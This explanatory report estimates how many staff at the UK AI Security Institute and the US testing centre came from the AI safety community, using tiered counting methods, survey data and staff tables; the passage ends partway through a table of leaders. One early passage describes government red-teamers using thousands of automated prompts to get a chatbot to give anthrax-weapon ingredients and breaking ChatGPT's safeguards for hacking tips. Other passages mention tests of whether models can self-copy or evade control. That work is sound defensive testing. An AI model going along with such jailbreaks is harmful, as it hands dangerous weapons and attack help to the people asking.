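# How far government AI testing depended on staff from the AI safety community

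## What government AI testing teams do and where they came from

Government AI testing teams employ researchers to examine the most advanced AI models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The British government set one up in April 2023, and the US government announced its own that November. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

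These teams had few experienced people to hire. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) slightly overstates the case in describing such testing as possible only inside AI companies until then, since ARC Evals, a small nonprofit team now called METR, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. ARC Evals belonged to the safety community, the researchers and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Governments recruited some of their testers from that community. It is uncertain how much the testing depended on these recruits, because nobody could observe what governments would have done without them.

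### What a test involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were frontier models when British officials tested them in 2024, but neither is close to the frontier now. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations cover ordinary skills such as programming or mathematics. A dangerous capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting outside human control. The British team, now called the AI Security Institute, studies the risk of models acting outside human control by examining whether they can do AI research on their own, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade attempts to control them.

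In one typical cyber test, the institute's researchers have a model attack a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly, The New York Times reported. The comparison with human time lets a minister who has never seen a network intrusion understand the result. Building such a test requires knowledge of how real intrusions unfold and skill in getting an AI model to perform at its best.

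The second skill is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Success in a dangerous capability evaluation shows that the model can complete the attack, whoever ran the test, but failure may reflect either the model's limits or the tester's lack of skill. A weak team could run the same 32 steps, see the model stall at step ten, and send ministers a reassuring report that is wrong. Even a strong team cannot remove this doubt. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not yet good enough to rule out all risks with confidence. The quality of the staff therefore affects how far anyone can trust a negative result, which is one reason to care where the staff came from.

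Testers also examine safeguards, the measures that stop a model from using a dangerous ability on request. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same group got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. They pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem.

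Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it, while the model can still be changed or held back. No law required companies to allow this. In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to early access. According to TIME, the government first asked for the models' weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials then realised they could do their planned tests through a chat interface, and dropped the request. The companies agreed not to log the government's tests or make testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. When a direct question would have touched on secrets, they asked a substitute question. Irving gave the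 example of asking about a harmless virus, on the reasoning that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about that virus could do the same for a dangerous one. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch.

The prime minister obtained the access, so the testers who later used it don't deserve the credit for it. Because the companies' servers never received classified material, at least part of the job was open to people with no background in secret weapons work. This made more people eligible from safety nonprofits, but also from universities.

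### The UK institute and the US centre

The British team began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 but gave no period for it, so the annual figure will probably rise, though it is unclear by how much.

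The American team has had less money and less stability. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, promised that it would "harness talent and expertise from NIST and the broader AI community", which left open how much would come from each. The commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name after a September 2026 executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

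The US center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). With a budget that small, a few recruits can make up a large share of the team, so a small error in counting them distorts that share more than it would for the British team.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | April 2023 as a taskforce; November 2023 as an institute | November 2023 |
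| Names | Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023); Frontier AI Taskforce (from September 2023); AI Safety Institute (from November 2023); AI Security Institute (since February 2025) | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (from June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (since autumn 2026) |
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
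| Budget | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | About $10m a year |
| Standing in late 2026 | Tests models before and after release; no regulatory power | Tests models under voluntary agreements; acting director; informal reporting to the White House |

Because the names keep changing, "the UK institute" and "the US centre" stand for each body at every stage of its life.

The US centre's position was still shifting in late 2026. It has had no permanent head since the resignation reported in July in Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a report by The Information of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee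 had backed a bill to put the centre into law. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but this may be slightly overstated, since NIST lists a guidance document on incident readiness under the centre's newest name.

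On paper, the US centre's remit is fairly narrow. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the centre to unclassified evaluations when it leads tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its job also includes assessing foreign models and developing evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Some of the bodies that might have replaced it are therefore already its partners.

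### The safety community, effective altruism and the talent pipeline

People often use these three terms interchangeably. The safety community is united by the subject its members work on. It includes alignment nonprofits, which study how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, and the safety teams of AI companies.

Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with available resources. Many of its members treat AI risk as a priority, and its donors fund much AI safety work. Others devote their money or careers to global health or animal welfare instead.

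The talent pipeline is the set of fellowships, courses, career advice and grants that bring people into AI safety work. Effective-altruist donors pay for many of these programs. Two well-known examples are MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

These groups overlap heavily, but a person can easily belong to one without the others. An engineer on OpenAI's safety team may never have met an effective altruist. A graduate student may accept a fellowship funded by an effective-altruist donor because the research is interesting and the stipend is good, and have no view on the movement. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, is harder to classify. He is a technology investor who backed Anthropic early and, according to The New York Times, sold his stake after joining the government. Anthropic has a large safety team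 and many ties to the safety community. Whether investing in it makes someone a member of that community depends on how membership is defined.

General descriptions of the workforce are little help in working out how many staff came from the AI safety community. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff come from "industry, academic and nonprofit labs", while The New York Times lists intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies. "Tech companies" would include a former Google DeepMind employee whether they had worked on its safety team or on making its models faster.

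### Counterfactuals and replaceability

A recruit's contribution to a testing team is the difference between what the team did with that recruit and what it would have done with the next candidate. Estimating the safety community's contribution therefore requires a counterfactual, which here is a claim about what would have happened if the community had supplied no staff. If half of a team came from the community, the community does not necessarily deserve credit for half of the testing, because other people would have filled at least some of their posts.

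Replaceability is the degree to which another available person would have done the same job about as well. In an invented example, a recruit does 10 units of useful work a year for three years, or 30 in total. The next-best candidate would have done 8 units a year but started six months later, for a total of 8 × 2.5 = 20. The recruit's contribution is the difference, 10 units, which is a third of the work the recruit did. The contribution would be zero if the next-best candidate were just as good and could start on the same day, and the full 30 if no suitable person would have taken the post.

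Delay can matter more than this calculation suggests. A test that is ready a month after a model's release is too late for pre-deployment testing, however good it is. The UK institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026, which a team that was still hiring could not have done.

The New York Times reports that UK institute staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Anyone replacing them would need both the skills and a reason to accept the salary. People who already believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic have such a reason. Others may have one too, such as wanting to serve the public or to work inside government for a couple of years, but counting everyone with the right technical skills would overstate how many people would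 take the job.

People who are each replaceable may not be replaceable as a group. Suppose a team has four posts and six qualified candidates, three of them from the safety community, and it hires those three and one other. If any one of the three had been unavailable, a spare candidate could have filled the post, so each of them looks fully replaceable. If all three had been unavailable, only three candidates would have remained for the four posts. Early recruits may also attract later ones, or write tests and software that their colleagues rely on. The group's contribution can therefore be much larger than the sum of its members' separate contributions.

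The simplest comparison keeps the institutes, their budgets and their access to models as they were, and changes only the staff. This is somewhat artificial, because without the safety community the British institute might have been smaller or might not have existed. TIME reports that at the Downing Street meeting, Sunak asked the company heads why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in the safety community, organised that declaration. Any such effect would have come from the community's advocacy, which is separate from the work its members did as institute staff.

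An estimate of the AI safety community's staffing contribution then depends on six judgments. Their order matters because a mistake in an early judgment affects all the later ones.

1. **Who counts.** A strict rule admits only people who came straight from a safety organisation. A loose one admits anyone who once held a grant from an effective-altruist donor.
2. **How many there were.** Their posts matter too, since a research director shapes more of the work than a junior engineer. The UK institute names its leaders publicly but gives only a total for its technical staff.
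3. **How scarce their skills were.** If thousands of machine learning engineers could have learned elicitation in a few months, the count says little about dependence.
4. **Who else could have done the work.** The main candidates are NIST's own scientists, the national laboratories, defence and intelligence agencies, and university research groups. Having the expertise is only part of it, because they also had to be free and willing to do this job.
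5. **How long that would have taken.** An alternative team that needed two more years would have missed several generations of models.
6. **What the team would have studied instead.** Network intrusion specialists might have built excellent cyber tests and never thought to ask whether a model could copy itself. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how serious one thinks the neglected risk is, which no count of staff can settle.

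## How to count recruits from the safety community

No full public census of either team exists, so anyone who wants a number has to build it person by person from partial records. Because the answer depends so much on who counts as a member of the safety community, it helps to count the same staff under three different rules.

The narrow tier includes people whose last employer before the institute was an alignment nonprofit, such as METR. The middle tier adds people who came from an AI company's safety team or a university alignment group. The broad tier adds anyone who had taken a fellowship, course or grant in the talent pipeline before accepting the job. The middle tier is probably the best single measure of recruitment from the safety community, while the broad tier is closer to a measure of the pipeline's reach.

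An engineer who left METR for a bank and joined the institute a year later would not count in the narrow or middle tiers, which go by last employer. The broad tier should include former employees of safety organisations, since it would be odd to count a five-week course and ignore two years' employment. Think tank staff are harder to classify. RAND is a large, general research organisation, but Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that it received more than $15 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity risks. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. RAND's donors alone should not place an analyst in any tier, because the count is meant to track where people worked, not who funded their employers. An analyst who personally held a fellowship or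 grant should enter the broad tier.

### A procedure for two counters

1. Choose a date and count only people in post on that day.
2. Choose the denominator. For questions about testing this should be technical staff, with secondees, contractors and visiting fellows on a separate list.
3. Write down which organisations and programmes belong to each tier before looking at any names.
4. For each person, record the grade, the last employer and team, and any contact with the pipeline, with dates and a source for each. Ignore contact that began after the person accepted the job.
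5. Mark a person as unknown where the record does not settle the matter. Do not treat an unknown as a no.
6. Have a second person classify the same names without seeing the first person's answers, then publish both sets.

The date of a count matters because these teams change quickly. Geoffrey Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he left Google DeepMind to join the UK institute in December 2023, started work in April 2024, and will soon leave to found an alignment nonprofit. A count for January 2024 would include him, a research director, only if it counted people who had accepted a job but not started.

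The count also depends on whether the fellowship came before the government job. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's list *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes a senior fellow who already works on national security policy at the UK institute. Without the rule about dates, a counter would credit the pipeline with supplying someone the government already employed.

Secondees and fellows get their own list because they may work for one organisation and be paid by another. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that two outside institutes sent senior staff to work in the British department responsible for AI policy. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in federal agencies. A fellow paid this way could work as a tester without being listed as an agency employee.

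The two counters should also allow for agreement by chance. Suppose a tenth of the staff belong to the narrow tier. Two people who each answered yes at random a tenth of the time would agree on 82% of the names (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the counters agree on 90% of names, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. That is mediocre, and they should tighten the rules and try again.

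### One invented team, three answers

The ten people below are invented.

| Invented recruit | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Researcher whose last job was at an alignment nonprofit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B. Engineer from an AI company's safety team | No | Yes | Yes |
| C. New PhD from a university alignment group | No | Yes | Yes |
| D. Bank software engineer who took a five-week AI safety course | No | No | Yes |
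| E. Machine learning postdoc who once held a grant from an effective-altruist donor | No | No | Yes |
| F. Engineer from the product team of B's old company | No | No | No |
| G. Network intrusion specialist from an intelligence agency | No | No | No |
| H. Microbiologist from a defence laboratory | No | No | No |
| I. Civil servant who took an AI policy fellowship after joining | No | No | No |
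| J. Tester whose name is not public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Share of the team** | **10–20%** | **30–40%** | **50–60%** |

A journalist could truthfully write that the safety community supplied a tenth of this team or half of it. The ranges arise because J might belong to any tier or none.

The middle tier's share is sensitive to how much detail public profiles give. If the profiles of B and F list only the company's name, nobody can tell the two apart and both become unknown. The middle share could then be anywhere from 20% to 50%, although the team hasn't changed.

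### Where the names come from

Official lists are useful for tracing the past employers of leaders, but of almost nobody else. The AI Security Institute gives individual past employers only for its leaders. For the US centre, Longterm Wiki's *Nextgov* entry summarises a news report of five leadership appointments in April 2024. The record is incomplete even for leaders. The UK government's register of interests for the UK institute's chair names an investment firm and a company he chairs, but the entry for previous employment reads "None declared".

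Author lists include more junior staff. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) names more than 40 contributors but doesn't list their past employers. It is a decent starting list for the UK institute, though not a random sample of its staff, because it favours people whose work is published and may omit testers whose results only ministers see. Author lists are less useful for the US centre if, as ABC News reported, it has stopped publishing research.

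Someone counting recruits would then look up each name on LinkedIn or a personal website. These profiles usually show a person's last employer, which is enough for the narrow tier. They are less reliable about which team someone worked on within a company, and least reliable about pipeline contact, because people choose whether to mention a short course or an old grant. Funders' grant lists and programmes' alumni pages can fill some of the gaps, but the broad tier will still depend most on what people chose to disclose.

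Freedom-of-information requests have produced limited evidence. *Response* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists civil servants whom the department appointed under exceptions to its normal recruitment rules between 4 July and 19 August 2024. Five were technical staff at the UK institute, one at Grade 7 and four at the grade below. DSIT withheld the names of everyone below the senior civil service and replaced their job titles with generic ones. The reply shows that the institute took on at least five technical people in about six weeks, but not where they came from. DSIT answered another request, for its numbers of temporary staff and contractors, by citing an exemption for information that it intends to publish later.

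### What the pipeline programmes publish

Another way to count recruits is to survey people who went through AI safety training programs about where they went next. MATS, a research fellowship, has surveyed its alumni several times. ARENA, a London course that teaches the engineering skills used in AI safety research, surveys each class as it finishes. None of the results below includes a figure for government testing teams.

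| Programme | When surveyed | Respondents | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | Early to mid 2024 | 72 (46% of alumni) | 78% doing alignment research, employed or independent |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | About five months later | 18 | 61% working full-time in AI safety |
| MATS, all cohorts to 8.1 | Third quarter of 2025 | 123 | Most at AI safety organisations |
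| ARENA 4.0 | October 2024 | 33 | 4 had full-time AI safety roles |
| ARENA 5.0 | May 2025 | 28 | 8 held offers of full-time AI safety work |
| ARENA 6.0 | October 2025 | 27 | 4 had confirmed full-time posts |
| ARENA 7.0 | February 2026 | 29 | 4 were in hiring processes |
| ARENA 8.0 | June 2026 | 26 | 6 had confirmed full-time posts |

The response rate alone makes the first MATS figure imprecise. The 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all and 85 who did not reply. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were. The survey also sorted people by the subject of their work, so an alumnus who tested models for the UK institute would presumably have chosen "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and been indistinguishable from the rest of the 49% who gave that answer.

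The 2025 survey is no better for counting government recruits. According to an unsigned analysis of the MATS data, engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond. Government was one of the employer types, but the breakdown by cohort has columns only for publications, funding, AI safety organisations and frontier labs. Among 18 respondents from one cohort, 94% appear under AI safety organisations and 100% under frontier labs, so these columns cannot be a list of where people work.

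ARENA has a much better response rate, since it surveys everyone who finishes, but it does not name the employers. At least one of its alumni probably works at the UK institute. The institute's staff gave careers talks to at least two classes, according to ARENA's 2025 and 2026 reports, and the course teaches students to use the institute's own testing software. The MATS website features an alumnus who leads a team at the institute, which shows that MATS alumni can get jobs there but not how often they do.

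80,000 Hours' job-board page *UK Government, AI Security Institute* listed six open roles in 2026. It shows that the institute's vacancies reached the pipeline's audience, but not who got the jobs. A recruit whose only link to the pipeline was seeing the advert there does not count in the broad tier, because they have taken no fellowship, course or grant.

The main American case is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to its advert, reposted as PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, more than 90% of its "dozens of alumni" moved into full-time policy and government roles. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation, reports more than 50 placements and says 100% stayed in policy or public service. The percentages may differ because of different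 dates or definitions. Neither figure separates model testing from other government work.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the Commerce Department among Horizon's hosts. Commerce is the US centre's parent, but it also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes a fellow who worked there. A Commerce placement therefore should not be counted towards the US centre unless the office is named. Named lists are more useful than percentages here because anyone can check the names against later staff records. Open Philanthropy published the names and placements of the 15 fellows in the first class of the programme that became Horizon.

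### Credit and belief

Programmes also tend to report good outcomes for people who were already headed for those jobs. All six ARENA participants with confirmed jobs in June 2026 had secured them before the course began. ARENA credits the course with two hiring processes that were still under way. Most of the eight with offers in 2025 had also arrived with them, and some took the course to prepare for the job. The broad tier therefore requires contact before the person accepted the post, not just before the first day of work.

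Even contact at the right time may not have influenced a recruit's career. ARENA selects applicants partly for their likelihood of pursuing AI safety, so many of them might have found jobs in the field anyway. Only 8% of the alumni in the 2024 MATS survey said the fellowship had contributed nothing to their progress through job interviews, but they could only guess how they would have done without it. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more convincing. MATS is well placed to do this because it had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 offers in its summer 2026 round.

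Going through one of these programmes does not prove that someone shares its funders' views. Horizon began with effective-altruist money, but its director told Politico that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks but said it did not require any particular worldview. Horizon's fellows seem to hold a mix of views, and the Washington Examiner reported that some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. Attending ARENA is better evidence of commitment to AI safety than a Horizon fellowship, because ARENA selects for that commitment, so a careful count would record which programme each person attended.

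### Correcting for the people nobody can see

The staff a counter can find probably differ from those the counter misses. Senior people have official biographies, and people from the safety community often publish under their own names, but a former intelligence officer may have no public profile. Kyle wrote in 2025 that the UK institute works closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess what advanced AI can do in dual-use science, and builds on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Staff of those bodies could do part of a test without appearing on any list of the institute's employees.

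A hypothetical team of 10 leaders and 90 junior staff shows how much the estimate can depend on which people a counter identifies. Suppose the counter identifies all the leaders and 30 of the junior staff, and finds that 6 people in each group came from the safety community. That is 12 of the 40 people identified, or 30%. But leaders are over-represented among those 40. If the other junior staff resemble the 30 identified, a fifth of all 90 came from the community. Those 18 people and the 6 leaders make up 24% of the team. Now suppose 20 of the unidentified junior staff came from security agencies and none of those 20 came from the community. If a fifth of the remaining 70 did, that is 14 people, and the community's share of the team falls to 20%.

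Both corrections rest on assumptions about people the counter has not identified. Without any assumptions, the community's share could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 60 missing people belonged to it, to 72%, if all of them did. The count can also understate the community's share, since a junior engineer who never mentions an old grant will look like an outsider.

Governments could narrow that range without naming anyone by publishing the number of technical staff in each tier. A request for the number who came from one small nonprofit would probably fail. In a reply about a different unit, published by Parallel Parliament as *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, the department refused to release figures that covered only a few staff because they could be identified. A request for the total in each tier would have a better chance because the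 numbers would be larger. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, so a new request should go there, though DSIT may still hold the early hiring records.

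## How many of the UK institute's testers came from safety organisations

When Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the taskforce in June 2023, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD that April to join. Almost everyone who later tested models for the UK institute therefore arrived after that, and most came from outside government. The evidence of their backgrounds consists of progress reports that describe the team in aggregate, a few lists of names and some short biographies. It supports a rough range for each tier, but not a proper count.

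### What the years of experience conceal

Hogarth measured the team's growth by its combined years of frontier AI research. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), he counted three years in June, all of them Rajkumar's, and more than 50 in September, 11 weeks later. The total was 150 in the Taskforce's second report (2023), published after 18 weeks. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported 168 for January 2024.

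A total of 150 years of experience could mean 15 people with ten years each or 50 people with three. For early 2024, Hogarth also gave a headcount of 23 technical researchers, which works out at about 7.3 years each. At that average, the September team would have had about seven researchers and the October team about 20. The September estimate is uncertain, since the team could have had five people averaging ten years each or ten people averaging five.

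One senior hire can also raise the total considerably. Geoffrey Irving had eight years of experience in machine learning when he accepted his post in December 2023. If Hogarth counted him in January, before he started work, those eight years made up almost half of the net rise from 150 to 168. Hogarth also did not define frontier experience. Rajkumar's three years probably included doctoral study, in which case a year of study counted as much as a year running a team at DeepMind.

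The team's total years of experience doesn't show how many of its members came from the safety community. A year at an alignment nonprofit and a year spent making a chatbot faster each add one to the total, so the team could have reached 150 years if all of its members came from the safety community or if none did.

### Five former employers

In the September report's only sentence about staff origins, Hogarth listed five places where team members had gained experience: Microsoft, DeepMind, two nonprofits (the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Both nonprofits belong to the safety community, so anyone who came straight from either goes in the narrow tier. Staff from the Berkeley centre go in the middle tier because it is a university group. DeepMind recruits go in the middle tier only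 if they worked on safety there, and Microsoft engineers would normally not go in any tier.

The list does not show that three-fifths of the team came from the safety community, because it names each employer once, whether it supplied one recruit or four. "Experience from" an organisation also need not mean that the recruit's last job was there, and one person can account for several names. For example, the biography of Alexandra Souly, a researcher on the institute's red team (the group that attacks models' safeguards), on MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* page includes both an internship at the Berkeley centre and a job as a software engineer at Microsoft. Whether or not she was at the institute in September 2023, a single recruit with her record would account for two of the five names, of which only the Berkeley centre is part of the safety community.

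A researcher who left the Berkeley centre's staff for the institute counts in the middle tier, but a former intern who worked elsewhere before joining the institute counts only in the broad tier. Someone who regards the centre as an alignment nonprofit based on a campus would move its staff up to the narrow tier. In a team of seven, reclassifying one person changes a tier's share by 14 percentage points.

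If the three safety organisations on the list represent three different people, each hired directly, then the narrow share in September 2023 was 2 in 7 (29%) and the middle share was 3 in 7 (43%), not counting anyone from DeepMind's safety teams. If all three names refer to old internships, both shares could have been zero.

Informal recruitment may have favoured the safety community in those months. Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join", and people who urge their contacts to test AI for catastrophic risks probably know others who worry about those risks. He didn't name the researchers or say how many of their contacts he hired.

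### The partner organisations

With so few staff, the taskforce relied on outside groups, and it had 11 partners by the end of October 2023. The first progress report listed six. Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty joined in October, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). The second progress report added Apollo Research and OpenMined. The same rules can classify each partner by the tier a person would enter if they moved straight from it to the institute.

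| Partner | What it is | Tier for a direct recruit |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks | Narrow |
| Redwood Research | Alignment nonprofit | Narrow |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit for AI safety research and policy support | Narrow |
| Apollo Research | Safety organisation that tests models for deception | Narrow |
| RAND | General research nonprofit | None |
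| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity firm | None |
| Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity consultancy | None |
| Faculty | AI company | None |
| Advai | AI testing company | None |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Nonprofit for new ways of governing technology | None |
| OpenMined | Nonprofit that builds open-source tools for AI governance | None |

Four of the 11 organisations (36%) belong to the safety community. The count rises to five (45%) if RAND is included because of Open Philanthropy's funding for its AI work. Each partner counts once, whether it gave a week of advice or had a contract to build a whole set of tests, and the progress reports do not give the size of the contracts.

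ARC Evals had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt, Apollo worked with the taskforce on loss of human control, and Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity. If the four safety organisations had declined, the taskforce would still have had specialist help with cybersecurity and biology, but probably very little with models that escape human control.

An organisation's label may not reflect the background of the person doing the work. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Trail of Bits project, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. Two partners also lent people directly. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment rather than as ordinary staff.

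The taskforce sometimes grouped its staff and partners together. Its second report credited "our research team and partners" with hundreds of papers and linked to three. One of these, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023), showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Of its seven authors, only Max Kaufmann lists the UK institute as his affiliation. Another lists Apollo, and the other five came from universities or worked independently. Counting all seven as institute staff would therefore be wrong for six of them, although one of the six, Asa Cooper Stickland of New York University, later joined the institute.

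By February 2024 the network had grown to more than 20 partners. Hogarth named only three of the new ones (Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse), too few to tell whether the safety community's share of the partners rose or fell.

### From 23 researchers to more than 100

The AI Security Institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had more than 30 by May, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It now has more than 100 technical staff.

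Some sources give larger staff figures. The AI Security Institute's job advert *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)* gives around 120 for the research unit, including programme managers. The AI Safety Institute's job advert *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* gives around 250 for the whole body. The New York Times was probably counting technical staff when it reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Twenty recruits from the safety community would be 20% of those 100 technical staff but 8% of the whole institute.

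Growth on this scale could easily have reduced the share of researchers who came from the safety community. If 8 of the 23 researchers in February 2024 (35%) came from that community, the institute would have needed about 27 more among its next 77 hires to keep the share constant. That is possible, since the pipeline was producing dozens of people at a time, but all of them also had job offers elsewhere or hoped to get them.

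The institute hired many specialists through an unusual route, without open competition. The department said it could not find their skills across government, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In return for allowing this, the Commission publishes the names of the better-paid appointees. The best named sample of later hires is the Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which lists 15 people the institute appointed between April and October 2025, each for 24 months.

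The list leaves out former employers, so it doesn't show which tier anyone belongs in. Four of the 15 people work in software engineering, three are research engineers, and one is the chief information security officer. Only one title, head of alignment, names a speciality that belongs mainly to the safety community. An institute of this size needs people to keep its computing systems running, and a good software engineer from a bank or a retailer can do that. The titles therefore suggest, but only weakly, that the safety community's share of staff was falling, since plenty of software engineers have also taken AI safety courses.

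Biographies suggest the opposite, at least for the broad tier. The MATS page lists six members of the red team as mentors and gives biographies for four.

- **Alexandra Souly** interned at the Berkeley centre, which puts her in the broad tier at least.
- **Asa Cooper Stickland** held a MATS fellowship, so he too is in the broad tier. His last job before the institute was as a postdoc with Sam Bowman at New York University, and he moves up to the middle tier if Bowman's group counts as an alignment group.
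- **Xander Davies**, who leads the team, founded and ran the Harvard AI Safety Team as a student. That is neither a fellowship nor a job, but it would be perverse to leave him out of the broad tier while admitting people who had merely taken a course.
- **Robert Kirk** came from a PhD at University College London, and his biography mentions no earlier contact with the pipeline. A short biography might simply omit it, so he stays unknown in the broad tier.

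None of the four appears to have come straight from an alignment nonprofit. Including the two people who have no biography, the narrow share is between 0 and 2 out of 6, and the broad share is between 3 and 6 out of 6. The sample is badly skewed because MATS is part of the pipeline, and its volunteer mentors are more likely than their colleagues to have come through that pipeline.

Other heads of research teams came the same way. MATS's *Alan Cooney* describes the leader of the autonomous systems team, which assesses what frontier models can do and the risks they pose, as a former investment consultant and start-up founder who took part in the fellowship in 2022. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* describes a similar route for the head of model transparency, who has a degree in computational biology and statistics. Cooney is a clear example of the broad tier, because he might never have moved into the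 field without the fellowship, although his last employer makes him look like a recruit from business.

Including Davies, three team leaders had pipeline ties, so people in the broad tier probably had more influence over the testing than their share of the headcount alone would give them.

### The leaders

Much more is publicly known about the institute's leaders than about its other staff. None of the 12 leaders below came directly from an alignment nonprofit, so only the middle tier distinguishes between them.

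| Leader | Role at the institute | Background | Middle tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair since June 2023 | Technology investor | No |
| Ollie Ilott | Director of the taskforce | Civil servant in Downing Street | No |
| Yarin Gal | Research director from 2023 | Oxford machine learning professor | No |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research in 2023 | Led a Cambridge group working on deep learning and alignment | Yes |
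| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director, announced October 2023 | Humane Intelligence; earlier led Twitter's machine learning ethics team | No |
| Jade Leung | Joined October 2023; chief technology officer, now vice-chair | Led OpenAI's governance team | Arguable |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | Led a safety team at Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director since 2024 | Oxford neuroscience professor | No |
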